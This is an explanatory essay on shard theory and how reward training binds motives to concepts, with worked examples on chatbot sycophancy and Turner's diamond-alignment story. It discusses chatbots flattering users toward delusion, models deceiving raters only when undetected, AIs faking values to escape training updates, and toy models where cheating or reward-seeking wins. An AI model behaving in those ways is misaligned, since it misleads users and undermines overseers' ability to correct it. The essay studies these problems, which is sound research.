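# Shard theory and proxy values: how a system could understand human values without being moved by them

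## Knowing what people value and being moved by it

Shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in 2022, tries to explain how people come to value things and how AI systems that learn in a similar way might come to have values too. It bears on an old worry in AI safety that a machine could understand human values very well and still have no motive to act on them. This is the knowing–caring gap, and current chatbots are a small example of it.

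In 2025 a chatbot encouraged a man named Allan Brooks into a delusional state. He got out of it partly by asking a second chatbot, which, in a fresh conversation, quickly flagged the first one's claims as ungrounded. Journalists at the New York Times then tested whether the second chatbot could also start encouraging such delusions, and it did. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) observe more generally that ChatGPT will readily agree that nobody should push a person toward psychosis, and can describe how to avoid doing so. Yet when conversations were drifting toward grand and ungrounded ideas, it gave users the answer they would like, telling them that they were "brilliant" and "touching on something important".

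Researchers call this sycophancy. They use the word loosely, as *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out, but the shared meaning is that a model adapts its output to please the user even when the result is wrong. To treat sycophancy as a gap between knowing and doing, researchers first have to show that the model knew the right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore uses only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. For example, a model may correctly subtract 12 from 18, then agree with a user who believes the result is 5. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also requires the model to keep its correct answer on multiple-choice questions when the options swap places. Some of those answers still flip once the user states a wrong opinion, and more of them flip when the user presses over several rounds.

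Personal advice can't be graded against an answer key, but a tester can check it for consistency by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each party's side. If the model backs whoever is telling the story, its two moral judgments contradict each other. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) therefore treats this pattern as the clearest sign of accommodation.

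Some of the agreement may occur because the model treats a user's claim as information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models go on relying on claims in the conversation even when they are no longer acting as that user's assistant, which is hard to explain by a tendency to please the user. The behaviour can also change between models. OpenAI reported that, on prompts built to elicit sycophantic replies, the share of such replies fell from 14.5 percent before GPT-5 to under 6 percent with it. The chatbot case is therefore decent evidence that a system can contain an accurate answer that doesn't control its output, but it is weak evidence about what does.

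### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger made the general claim in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He imagined asking a superintelligent genie to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. The genie might have been too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, or it might have hated him. Bensinger argued that people overlook the possibility that the genie understood the wish perfectly but had goals unrelated to what he meant.

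He was answering a common objection. Richard Loosemore had argued that a machine confused enough to read "maximize human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused about everything else to be dangerous. Bensinger replied that this runs two things together. A superintelligence would indeed have an accurate model of what the wisher wants. It doesn't follow that its goals point at that part of the model. Nor can the programmers borrow the finished machine's understanding when they write its goals, because they have to write them first, into an early system that doesn't yet understand much. Once the system does understand, its existing goals determine what it does with the knowledge. (The title misleads a little here. Bensinger's genie cares a great deal, about the goal that the programmers actually wrote down.)

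Behind the argument is a standard model of a rational agent, which keeps knowledge and goals in separate places. The agent gives each possible action *a* a score:

score(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*. P(*s* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to an outcome if it takes the action, so P holds everything the agent knows. U(*s*), the utility function, is how much the agent values the outcome. Learning improves P but doesn't change U. If the agent finds out exactly which outcomes people would be glad of, it can predict their reactions very well, and it will use those predictions to get whatever U scores highly. If U scores praise highly, the agent will get very good at telling people what they want to hear.

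Critics have pointed out that nobody writes a U for a language model, so an argument about badly written goals may not apply to today's systems. That seems right about the 2013 version. Yudkowsky and Soares restate the claim so that it doesn't depend on a programmer writing the goal. In their account of the chatbot cases, under a heading that says the AI knows better and just doesn't care, they describe modern AIs as grown by developers. The developers choose a training target and get "brittle proxies" of it, which are drives that produce the desired behaviour for a while but are only loosely connected to the target. They concede that chatbots don't appear to pursue flattery strategically. ChatGPT, for example, doesn't recruit a rich user to find it more people to flatter. They see instead a local pull towards flattery that persists even while the system can describe what is wrong with it.

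*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that the concept of free people getting what they want occurs in the text that language models learn from, but doubts that an AI picks up preferences just from meeting concepts. Even if it did, "what people want" has many readings, and in the supplement's view most would lead somewhere people would hate. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds real force in the concern about alien motives but is less worried. He thinks developers needn't build systems with long-term goals that would have to stay good under extreme optimization. The two texts disagree about how much precision safety requires. Shard theory addresses a separate question, which is how training gives a system any motive at all.

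### Values as influences on decisions

Pope and Turner wrote *Shard Theory* (2022), a sequence of essays for the online forum LessWrong, with Charles Foster and Logan Smith. Pope was a doctoral student in computer science, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The center's summary of the main essay, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, defines human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that grew out of reward. In its example, a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and the thoughts that led to the smile ("I'll tell that joke") grow stronger. Later, when the friend is around, those thoughts make the person more likely to spend time with him again.

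A shard is a set of such learned influences that grew from similar past rewards. The term is broader than "value." Leon Lang's *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* quotes the original essay's example of donuts, which few people would list among their values, though plenty of people have a donut shard. "Contextually activated" means that the influence operates only in some situations. The donut shard has a large effect when someone walks past a bakery and none when they fill out a tax return. At least at the start, no single U combines these influences. A person's apparent goals are the combined effect of many influences.

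The theory has two kinds of learning in it, and both have counterparts in the making of a chatbot.

One is learning by prediction. Language models begin with pretraining, in which a program feeds a large amount of text to a neural network. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and the program adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. A baby does something comparable when it anticipates what is at the edge of its vision and then looks. A system can more easily predict how a quarrel or an advice column continues if it represents what the people in it want. A concept is an internal representation that a system uses to model something, whether diamonds or a person's welfare. The system's concepts and predictive machinery together make up its world model.

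The other is reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely in similar situations. Nobody has to supply the correct action. With chatbots, the score often reflects which of two answers human raters preferred. Reward provides little information compared with a library of text, and David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, argues that reward alone could not turn a random network into a capable system in a complicated world. According to shard theory, prediction therefore builds most of the world model, and reward determines which parts of it come to influence decisions.

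The evidence is mixed on whether sycophancy fits this division, with pretraining supplying the knowledge and human raters the urge to please. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers found large models already agreed with users after pretraining alone, while a rerun on OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no such agreement until later training. Learning to predict text can make a model agreeable without any reward for it, because text contains many examples of people agreeing with each other.

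### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner use the example of a baby who likes juice to explain how a value forms. The baby's genes have wired a simple circuit that fires when sugar touches the tongue. The circuit can't recognise juice or a juice pouch, which the baby has yet to learn about, and they think genes couldn't specify in advance where in the brain that learning will end up.

One day, while flailing about, the baby gets some juice into its mouth and the circuit fires. This is a reinforcement event, in which reward arrives and changes how the learner will decide later. Through credit assignment, whose details matter a lot and are covered in the next section, the brain strengthens the computations that had just been steering the baby. Those computations were responding to a pouch within reach, so the baby is now a little more likely to grab a pouch the next time it can reach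 one, though so far this is hardly more than a reflex.

Meanwhile the baby goes on predicting, and learns that objects still exist when they are out of sight and that crawling changes what is nearby. The grabbing habit can use this knowledge because it is in the same brain as the world model. A baby that expects a juice pouch behind it may turn around, and if it then gets juice, turning is reinforced too. Many such occasions produce the juice shard, a cluster of influences on behaviour that are triggered by different circumstances and have all led to juice. When the child is old enough to imagine how a plan would turn out, the shard favours plans whose imagined result includes juice. Pope and Turner liken this to bidding, with other shards bidding for other plans.

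Although the sugar circuit supplied the reward, the child ends up wanting juice, because credit assignment can strengthen only computations that actually ran. The baby's computations involved the pouch, and later the concept of juice. None of them involved the sugar circuit, because the baby had no concept of it. The child may learn about the circuit at school years later, but by then the juice shard has formed. The shard gives no support to a plan to set off the circuit directly with an electrode, because that plan would bring no juice.

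Udell uses heroin as an example in adults. People know that it would activate their reward circuitry more strongly than almost anything else, but most avoid it because they foresee what the habit would do to everything else they value. This fits shard theory, but it is not strong evidence because fear of overdose or prison could also explain why people avoid heroin.

The juice story is more an illustration than a finding. Twin studies indicate that genes account for part of the variation in people's biases, so experience with reward can't fully explain how people differ. Udell adds that shard theory doesn't explain how people get better, over a lifetime, at learning from their mistakes, and he expected it would probably fail. Lang treats it as a theory of human values but, for AI, as a way of framing the problem that had not yet made enough precise predictions. Turner himself has said that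 calling it a theory may have been a mistake.

Soares also uses sugar as an example, but draws a more pessimistic lesson. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led them to eat healthily in the ancestral environment, but that people then invented Oreos. He treats evolution as the trainer, whereas Pope and Turner treat the reward circuitry as the trainer and look at learning within one lifetime. In both versions, the learner comes to want something other than what the training process was selecting for. Neither version guarantees that the learner will want what a trainer had in mind, although the juice example looks reassuring because the child wants a real thing in the world rather than its own reward signal.

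Udell illustrates this with a lollipop instead of the pouch. He supposes that the brain's credit assignment is crude and strengthens more or less everything that steered behaviour in the last thirty seconds. Before tasting the sugar, the baby saw a bright red disk and cried until somebody brought the lollipop closer. Anything the baby can represent that reliably accompanies the reward may come to influence its later decisions. A proxy concept is one that accompanied the intended concept in training but need not accompany it afterwards.

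In chatbot training, the quality that raters mean to reward often appears alongside others. Helpful answers, for example, usually also please the rater. After pretraining, the model has concepts of both helping and pleasing, so rewarding such an answer could increase the influence of either concept on later answers.

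## How reward ties a motive to a concept

When a chatbot's answer both helps and pleases the user, the influence each concept gains from the reward can be calculated. The juice story relied on a common summary of shard theory, that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Turner later withdrew this as a general claim. It is adequate for the baby example, but it misdescribes how a concept first gains influence.

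### Reward as an updater

The summary comes from Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), published about six weeks before the main essay on shard theory. In it, he argues against the belief that a system trained with reward will want reward once it is smart enough. He defines "wanting reward" behaviourally, as reliably preferring getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without the reward.

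His main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in the brain. Beforehand the person had been thinking that it would be fun to see their friends, that the pizza shop was nearby, and that the slice in front of them was theirs to eat. Credit assignment makes those thoughts and decisions more likely in similar situations. None of them was about reward, so the meal hasn't made the person any keener on reward. Someone who sat there thinking about their reward circuitry would be different, because credit assignment would pick up that thought too. After enough such meals they would more and more often do things for the sake of reward. Turner accepts this as one path to reward-seeking. (He also concedes in a footnote that most people, unless they were very hungry, would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.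 So he doesn't think people are indifferent to reward, only that it usually isn't their main motive.)

Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward." Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens habits such as grabbing the trash in the middle of the camera's view. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner asks why it would press the button itself. Pressing would make it more likely to press again, but its training has built habits about trash and no interest in being updated. If it cares about trash being put away, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, since it can foresee that pressing would make it care about buttons.

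This depends on the order of events. A robot that bumped the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do, much as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

Turner disputes the common argument that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects for high reward. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things. He also makes a more exact argument, using an agent that gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, which is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so an agent that wants reward has no advantage over one that wants to reach the goal or red objects.

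The reply works, but the intended goal has no advantage over redness either. If raters reward every helpful answer and nothing else, and every helpful answer pleases them, total reward doesn't distinguish a model motivated to help from one motivated to please.

Theorems guarantee that certain reinforcement learning algorithms find the policy with the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of estimated values for every situation and passes high values back from each situation to its neighbours. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would spread back until the agent set off to get it. But a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. Real agents explore far less than the theorems require, so Turner thinks the theorems don't apply to them.

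In September 2023, Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients, which are learning rules that adjust behaviour directly and don't plan with a model of the world. The limit isn't clear-cut, because a network trained by such a rule may itself learn to plan. The essay also left open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model, and Turner has since revised his view on that question. In a review posted under the essay, Olli Järviniemi defends a modest version of its claim. He thinks some forms of reward-seeking are very likely, but that this doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning alone.

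### The update rule

On 15 November 2022, Turner corrected the original text, which had described policy gradients as reinforcing the computations that came before the reward. He wrote that this is "not true in general." In the new wording, training uses reward to make certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. This leaves open which changes inside the network make those actions more likely.

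A small case shows the difference. The rule in it comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who set out a family of policy gradient rules called REINFORCE. Take a unit that can either give a certain answer or hold back. It gives the answer with probability

p = sigmoid(w_a·x_a + w_b·x_b)

where sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s). The sigmoid turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 0.5 and large positive numbers come close to 1. Let a be the concept "they will approve" and b the concept "this helps them." The numbers x_a and x_b are how strongly each concept is active at the moment. The weights w_a and w_b are the links from the concepts to the action, and binding consists of a link moving away from zero.

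After the unit has acted and received reward R, each weight changes by

Δw = η·R·(1 − p)·x

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The factor (1 − p)·x is the rate at which the logarithm of p rises as the weight rises. A positive reward therefore moves each weight in the direction that would have made the action more probable, and a negative reward moves it the other way. (If the unit held back, the factor is −p·x, so a reward for holding back makes the action less likely next time.)

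Williams proved that updates of this kind, averaged over many trials, move the weights in a direction that increases expected reward, so it is fair to describe the training process as maximizing reward. That description doesn't automatically apply to the trained unit. R appears in the rule only as a multiplier on changes to the links, and nothing there gives the unit a concept of R or a link from one.

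### Three answers and two raters

Suppose η is 0.2 and both weights start at zero. A user asks for feedback on a draft, and the honest answer is one they'll like. Both concepts are active, but approval is more prominent, with x_a = 1 and x_b = 0.5. Because the weights are zero, p is 0.5. The unit gives the answer, and the rater rewards it with R = 1. w_a rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.10, and w_b rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

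This one step supports the correction by showing that a concept can become a motive for an act it did not help cause. Both links were zero when the unit acted, so neither concept influenced the choice, which was a coin toss. Each concept still gained influence, because it was active and a stronger link from it would have made the answer more likely. The part of the juice story that still holds is that a concept with x = 0 gains nothing, so a baby without a concept of its sugar circuit can't form a link from one.

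Next the unit tells the user an unwelcome truth. Only b is active, again at 0.5, and the rater penalises the answer with R = −1, which cuts w_b to about 0.001. Then the unit flatters the user, with only a active. The rater rewards the answer, and w_a rises to about 0.195. After three answers, approval has almost all the influence.

The result reverses if the last two answers are given to a rater who rewards answers for being beneficial. This rater rewards the unwelcome truth and penalises the flattery.

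| Answer | Active concepts | Reward follows approval: w_a, w_b | Reward follows benefit: w_a, w_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome help | a = 1, b = 0.5 | 0.100, 0.050 | 0.100, 0.050 |
| Unwelcome truth | b = 0.5 | 0.100, 0.001 | 0.100, 0.099 |
| Flattery | a = 1 | 0.195, 0.001 | 0.005, 0.099 |

Both raters may have meant to reward help, but the rule depends only on the rewards they gave and the concepts that were active at the time.

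Approval can end up with the larger weight even if the trainers make no mistakes. Suppose every answer in training is of the welcome kind, with the same activations, and training continues until p reaches 0.95. The weights grow in a two-to-one ratio, reaching about 2.36 for approval and 1.18 for benefit. When only approval is active, the unit will flatter 91 percent of the time. When only benefit is active, it will tell the unwelcome truth 64 percent of the time. If benefit had been the more prominent concept, these figures would have been reversed.

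Turner expects salience to matter in real networks too. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), he imagines training an AI to value diamonds and predicts that more strongly activated concepts will have more effect on the gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. He also passes on Charles Foster's suggestion to put a label reading "diamond" under the diamond, so that the network's diamond concept is fully active when the reward arrives.

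The order of events also matters, because the update shrinks as p grows. At p = 0.95 the factor (1 − p) is 0.05, a tenth of its value at p = 0.5. If raters had first rewarded plain flattery until p was 0.95, the welcome help in the table would have added only 0.005 to w_b instead of 0.05, because approval alone would already have made the answer nearly certain.

Correcting a strong link is slow for the same reason. A penalty for flattery lowers w_a by only 0.01 at p = 0.95, compared with 0.10 at p = 0.5. Rewarding the unit for holding back would lower w_a by 0.19, but the unit holds back only one time in twenty. Counting both kinds of event, correction at p = 0.95 is about a fifth as fast as at p = 0.5. Early bindings can therefore persist for a long time, though in this example steady penalties would eventually undo them.

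A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* doubted that the order of updates matters as much in very large networks, because each update changes such a network only slightly and the updates come closer to adding up in any order. The commenter added that developers usually train larger networks on more data, which might make order matter more again. Nobody in that discussion had measurements.

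### What real training adds

The example uses an old rule, but related methods are still in use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that early work on chatbots built on PPO, a more elaborate policy gradient method, and that REINFORCE-style algorithms have since shown promise because they are simpler and need less memory. Real training differs from the example in several ways that affect which concept reward ties a motive to.

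Trainers usually subtract the reward they expected from the reward an answer receives. Williams also gives this version, replacing R with R minus a running estimate of the reward. If answers have been earning 0.8 on average, an honest answer that earns 0.5 counts as −0.3 and weakens the concepts behind it, even though the rater gave it a positive score. A model whose flattery has raised the average would therefore be penalised for answers that people found merely acceptable.

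A chatbot's reply consists of hundreds of small choices of words, but often gets only a single score at the end. OpenAI's tutorial *Extra Material* sets out the simplest version of the training rule, in which every choice gets credit for the whole reward. OpenAI proves that trainers can ignore rewards that came before a choice, because on average these contribute nothing, but that doesn't help when the only score comes at the end. A flattering first sentence still gets full credit for the reward earned by the sound advice after it, and only a comparison over many replies can separate their effects.

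The example also keeps the concepts fixed. In a real network, earlier layers compute a concept's activity, and reward changes the weights in those layers too. It could sharpen the concept of approval, blend it with the concept of benefit, or create a concept people have no word for. Turner guesses that updates most easily build on concepts the network already has. Someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals, which only slightly extends what they know. Turner admits that he is describing imagined updates in English and isn't certain that this is legitimate.

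In the example, both links can grow from the same reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) instead looks at motives that compete, so that one gains share only when another loses it. Its model has an aligned motive and a misaligned one that complete the training task equally often, plus a third that mostly fails. Each update favours a motive in proportion to how often the model already acts on it. The two successful motives get the same reward, so whichever started out more common pulls further ahead. Geodesic ran the model from three different starting mixtures. Success on the training task rose identically in all three runs, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations.

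Chance can have the same effect as a head start. In a related simulation where two actions were equally rewarded and started out even, small batches of samples were enough to tip individual runs toward one action or the other. When honest work succeeded on 80 percent of tasks and a cheat on all of them, a model with a head start toward honest work learned it first, but switched to the cheat after enough further training. Geodesic warns that none of these results prove anything about language models.

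*Physics of RL* (2026) considers a model that trains on many tasks, and compares habits that work on one task with reasoning about how the work will be graded, which might be useful on all of them. Training on one task strengthens that task's habit and does little for the others, whereas reasoning about grading may carry over from task to task. If it does, and if it also makes the model more successful on average, then adding more varied tasks lets this reasoning become dominant even if it is rarer at the start. The essay offers this as a hypothesis to test, and the conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Turner had raised a similar possibility in 2022. The argument also applies beyond reward-seeking, since a concept of helping that was active on every task would have the same advantage.

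### What keeps a concept in place

In Turner's story in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the AI gets its concept of a diamond from pretraining, and trainers first reward it for approaching diamonds. They then move on to mazes and chess, always with a diamond at the end. The AI also keeps learning to predict, and might form stranger concepts that could replace the diamond one. Turner thinks they won't, because each reward credits the diamond concept again. He calls this "job security" for the concept. The flattery example is similar, in that a new link has little to gain once another is established.

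Leon Lang didn't understand what this crediting involved. Turner answered that the policy gradient credits the circuit that recognises diamonds as responsible for the reward, and so retains the concept in the network's weights. Lang had thought instead that the circuit stays because it is useful for predicting the world, and that its existence has nothing to do with reward.

Lang and Turner are partly discussing different quantities. Lang's point concerns x in the update rule, which represents whether the network can still recognise the thing. Job security makes more sense for w, the link from recognition to action. Lang's argument about whether the concept itself survives is stronger within Turner's own story, because the AI there never stops learning to predict. Turner's answer is stronger when developers stop training on prediction after pretraining, because later updates then come only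 from reward.

Lang went on to argue that the link could fade too. He wrote a simple version of shard theory as a formula:

f(o) = softmax(Σ a_i(o)·f_i(o))

Here o is what the agent observes, f_i(o) is the set of scores that shard i gives to the possible actions, and a_i(o) is how strongly that shard is active in the situation. The softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities for several actions, as the sigmoid does for one. If the agent is then trained to solve a maze, training could change the diamond shard's scores so that this shard solves it. Training could also reduce the diamond shard's activity in mazes and form a new shard to solve them, which may be simpler if the diamond shard has already become complicated. If new shards replace it in this way on enough tasks, the diamond shard ends up with no influence.

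Turner didn't find this mechanism especially plausible but agreed that the shard could lose influence in some way. He thought the important question was how much it would lose, and that an agent that likes both games and diamonds will still make diamonds. He noted that people who take up a fun new activity don't lose their other important values. This comparison is only moderately reassuring, because people with a new hobby usually still see their friends and find it rewarding, while a long run of training on mazes or code may not include any reward for making diamonds.

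If prediction is enough to sustain a concept, as Lang holds, the knowing–caring gap can persist. A system can keep an accurate concept of welfare for as long as that helps it predict, whether or not the concept influences what the system does. If concepts needed reward to survive, a system that got no reward for acting on people's welfare would gradually lose its understanding of welfare as well.

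## The case that training can reach the intended concept

If reward strengthens whichever concepts are active when it arrives, trainers can try to arrange the rewards so that the intended concept gains the most. Turner's diamond story in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* follows such an attempt from start to finish, with a robot as the AI. He chose diamonds because they let him leave out the complexity of human values and still ask whether training can produce an intended motive. (For the same reason, he doesn't mind that the AI in the story kills everyone. The training has succeeded if the AI then makes a lot of diamonds.)

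Turner says he made up many of the details and that many will turn out to be wrong. This is also not his best guess at how people will build advanced AI. He claims that a very simple plan, rewarding the AI for going near diamonds, has no obvious fatal flaw, and that the remaining difficulties look like ordinary research problems.

### Prediction before reward

The AI first learns to predict a large body of data that contains more about diamonds than usual. It then learns to imitate humans acting in a simulation, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By the end of this stage it should have a concept of a diamond much like a person's, because that concept helps it predict both the data and the people.

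The trainers start rewarding the robot for approaching diamonds only after it can recognise them. Turner therefore expects the most direct change to the network to be a link from seeing a diamond to moving towards it. In a comment, he estimates that this stage takes 50 to 1,000 trials.

The stage has to come early, while the robot doesn't yet connect its thoughts over long stretches of time and knows nothing about its training. It therefore can't fake an interest in diamonds, for example by secretly preferring shiny things but collecting the reward so that training leaves this preference alone. The trainers see how the robot actually tends to behave, and their rewards change those tendencies directly, through what Turner calls "honest" updates.

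### Decoys

A robot that has only ever met diamonds could just as well have learned to approach gems, shiny objects or any object at all. The trainers therefore put other things in the diamond's place and penalise the robot for approaching them. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* gives six example scenes:

| What is in front of the robot | Result of approaching | Proxy that this counts against |
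|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Reward | |
| Sapphire | Penalty | "Go to gems" |
| White shiny object, not a diamond | Penalty | "Go to shiny objects" |
| Small object, not a diamond | Penalty | "Go to small objects" |
| Five chairs | Penalty | "Go to objects" |
| Nothing | No reward | "Keep moving" |

The update rule from the previous section shows how this works. Suppose a unit has three concepts, diamond, gem and shiny, each with activity 1 when present. All the links start at zero, and the learning rate is again 0.2. The unit approaches a diamond and gets a reward of 1, so all three links rise to 0.10. Next it approaches a sapphire and gets a reward of −1, which lowers the gem and shiny links to about 0.01. Approaching the white shiny object then lowers the shiny link to about −0.09. The diamond link stays at 0.10 because neither decoy activated the diamond concept.

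Turner expects that few other concepts in the network would separate rewarded from unrewarded approaches as simply as "diamond" does. The six scenes don't quite guarantee this, because a link that responded only to colourless gems would pass all of them and later send the robot to a colourless topaz. Trainers could add a topaz to the list. Turner also suggests a more systematic method of finding which features inside the network respond to a diamond, then changing the scenes until only the diamond feature fits the rewards. That would require tools good enough to find the rival features.

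Some evidence from language models suggests that the choice of training examples matters a great deal. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI alignment podcast, Pope described research on models trained to judge whether one sentence logically implies another. A model may represent this relationship well after pretraining, but further training can still make its answers depend on something shallower, such as how many words the sentences share. It then gets every training example right and fails on new ones. According to Pope, researchers can predict from the training data which of the two the model will use. Natural decoys here would be pairs of sentences that share many words although neither implies the other.

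### The weaker shards

The mazes and chess games that follow may create shards of their own, but every task strengthens the diamond shard because each one ends at a diamond. The trainers also penalise the robot for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50 percent chance of five, which yields two and a half on average. This is meant to make the robot pursue more diamonds instead of settling for a few.

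By the end of training, the AI has picked up other motives. It likes games, and it seeks power because power was useful in many of its tasks. It also has a shard for human approval and another for reward. Approval and reward are proxies that could have displaced diamonds, but Turner predicts that both shards will stay weak.

Approval remains a weak influence on the robot because most of the rewards in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* aren't primarily caused by anyone's approval. The robot's concept of approval is therefore unlikely to be active when a reward arrives, and rewards don't strengthen inactive concepts. The small influence that remains operates near people, in settings like those of the robot's early training.

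The robot can't aim at reward until it understands something about its training, and by then diamonds already guide its behaviour. Turner also expects the diamond concept to be more strongly active during updates. Once the robot has a concept of reward, updates can strengthen that concept too, and he thinks the gambles might do so. The resulting shard would favour getting reward in situations where reward used to be easy to get.

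Neither explanation carries over well to chatbots. When human raters score a chatbot's answers, their approval directly causes the reward, so a concept of approval is much more likely to be active and useful. A language model may also have been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its first reward. Turner's reasoning predicts weak proxies in his own set-up, but it could easily predict strong ones in a chatbot.

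### Why a strong shard might be enough

Turner can accept the extra shards because he wants an AI with a powerful diamond shard, even if it has others. He describes the equivalent aim for human values as "an AI which really helps people, among other goals." He is also not very worried about occasional mistakes in training. If a trainer accidentally rewards the robot near a wall, an irrelevant habit, such as turning around near walls, becomes slightly stronger. Turner expects the diamond shard to weaken gradually as mistakes accumulate, although a very weak one might disappear altogether. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this overlooks a more dangerous kind of mistake, rewarding the robot for approaching convincing fake diamonds.

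Turner's tolerance rests partly on how people come to value things. Human reward circuitry responds to fairly crude signals, such as the smile in CHAI's example. It doesn't contain a definition of friendship or detect whether a friend's life is going well, yet people come to care about their friends. They also care about food and being liked, but this doesn't usually stop them from caring about their friends. Turner makes the same point about diamonds, which some people come to value without a precise reward system and without anyone settling how pure a diamond has to be.

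An AI might still find something that activates its diamond concept more strongly than a real diamond does, but Turner doubts that it would search for such a thing. A person could search for the plan that would most convince them they were spending time with friends, but they don't, because they can foresee that they would end up daydreaming with no friends present. A commenter asked how such a search differs from thinking very hard about what to do, since that also selects plans for their appeal. Turner answered that he was confident the two are different and referred the commenter to his other essays.

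Pope draws a stronger conclusion from the human case, telling AXRP that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, through the same process as people do. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph will match the original's colours more exactly than a second painter could, but the painter may reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. People can't list everything that matters about human values, so Pope would rather copy the process that produces them.

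He thinks AI training, with its mix of prediction and reward, already resembles that process. As evidence he cites studies that compare the activity inside language models with recordings from the brain's language areas. A simple linear formula can predict the recordings from the model's activity, and its predictions are much better with a trained model than with a random one. These studies are evidence about how brains and models represent language, but they provide little evidence about whether reward creates motives in the same way in both.

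Pope also points out that blind people have much the same morals as sighted people, although they learn from quite different data. He takes this as evidence that morality is surprisingly easy to learn. But blind people presumably have much the same reward circuitry as everyone else, and they grow up in the same families. The comparison suggests that people can learn similar values despite perceiving the world very differently, but it doesn't test whether this holds when rewards differ as much as a chatbot's do from a child's.

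Pope thinks the human case shows that prediction plus reward can produce real values. He doesn't claim that it guarantees a good result, because some humans are evil. The rest of his optimism comes from how neural networks generalise.

### Whether good behaviour generalises

Filan suggested a more pessimistic reading of shard theory. If people's values depend on which concepts they happened to learn and in what order, and if people don't pursue what their reward circuitry responds to, then a trainer should have great trouble steering an AI's values. Pope replied that trainers don't have to reproduce anyone's exact values, and that the most important thing is for the AI to want to keep being good. He thinks this desire is much simpler than the details of good behaviour, and that networks learn simple things more easily.

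He uses "simple" to mean that the output doesn't change much when the input changes, and he argues that this favours honesty. Unlike a model that is always honest, a model that deceives its raters only when it can get away with it has to work out each time whether they would notice, and a tiny detail of the situation may change the answer.

Filan answered that "do whatever the raters will score highly" is also a simple rule, and that a model that did what people really want would have to keep track of the cases where the ratings are wrong. Pope agreed that training pushes a model towards what raters score highly. He doubted that this would generalise into something like killing everyone or taking over the rating system, because he expects a model to repeat the kinds of thinking that earned high ratings rather than pursue the ratings themselves. His agreement is still a substantial concession.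 His argument from simplicity gives some reason to expect honesty over selective deception, but little reason to expect a concept of benefit to prevail over a concept of approval.

On AXRP, Pope gave the example of an agent trained to run through mazes to cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When researchers moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. Pope granted that this is worrying if the question is whether the agent learned the programmer's goal, but he found it reassuring that the agent kept doing what it had done in training. If behaviour carries over that consistently, trainers can experiment until they find training that leads to acceptable behaviour elsewhere. In this case they could have moved the cheese around during training, as Turner's trainers do with their decoys, but they would first have had to suspect that the agent was learning to go to the corner.

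Pope also believes that good judgement generalises further than ability. He said that nobody knows which 20 proteins one would need first to build molecular machines out of biology, but it is clear that one should not use such machines to take people apart. He had also tested successive OpenAI models with trick questions. In one, an AI is considering experimental brain surgery on someone and simulates their reaction. The simulated patient is delighted and says to go ahead at once, but admits that they would never have agreed before the surgery. Two early models answered wrongly. The answer from GPT-4, which was then new, identified such an extreme change in someone's preferences as a reason to worry.

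These examples are about what a model or a person can judge when asked, and the flattering chatbots could also judge well when asked. Pope's questions are therefore better evidence that models were learning what people value than that they were becoming more motivated by it.

### From diamonds to people

The diamond story works only if the AI has a usable concept of a diamond. Turner relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, which says that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. One commenter thought he was vastly overestimating how natural the diamond concept is. The story also depends on the early link lasting. Another commenter found it too good to be true that the quirks of gradient descent would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that sounding too good to be true is no reason for the approach to fail, and that good learning methods may well have such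 properties if some people have them.

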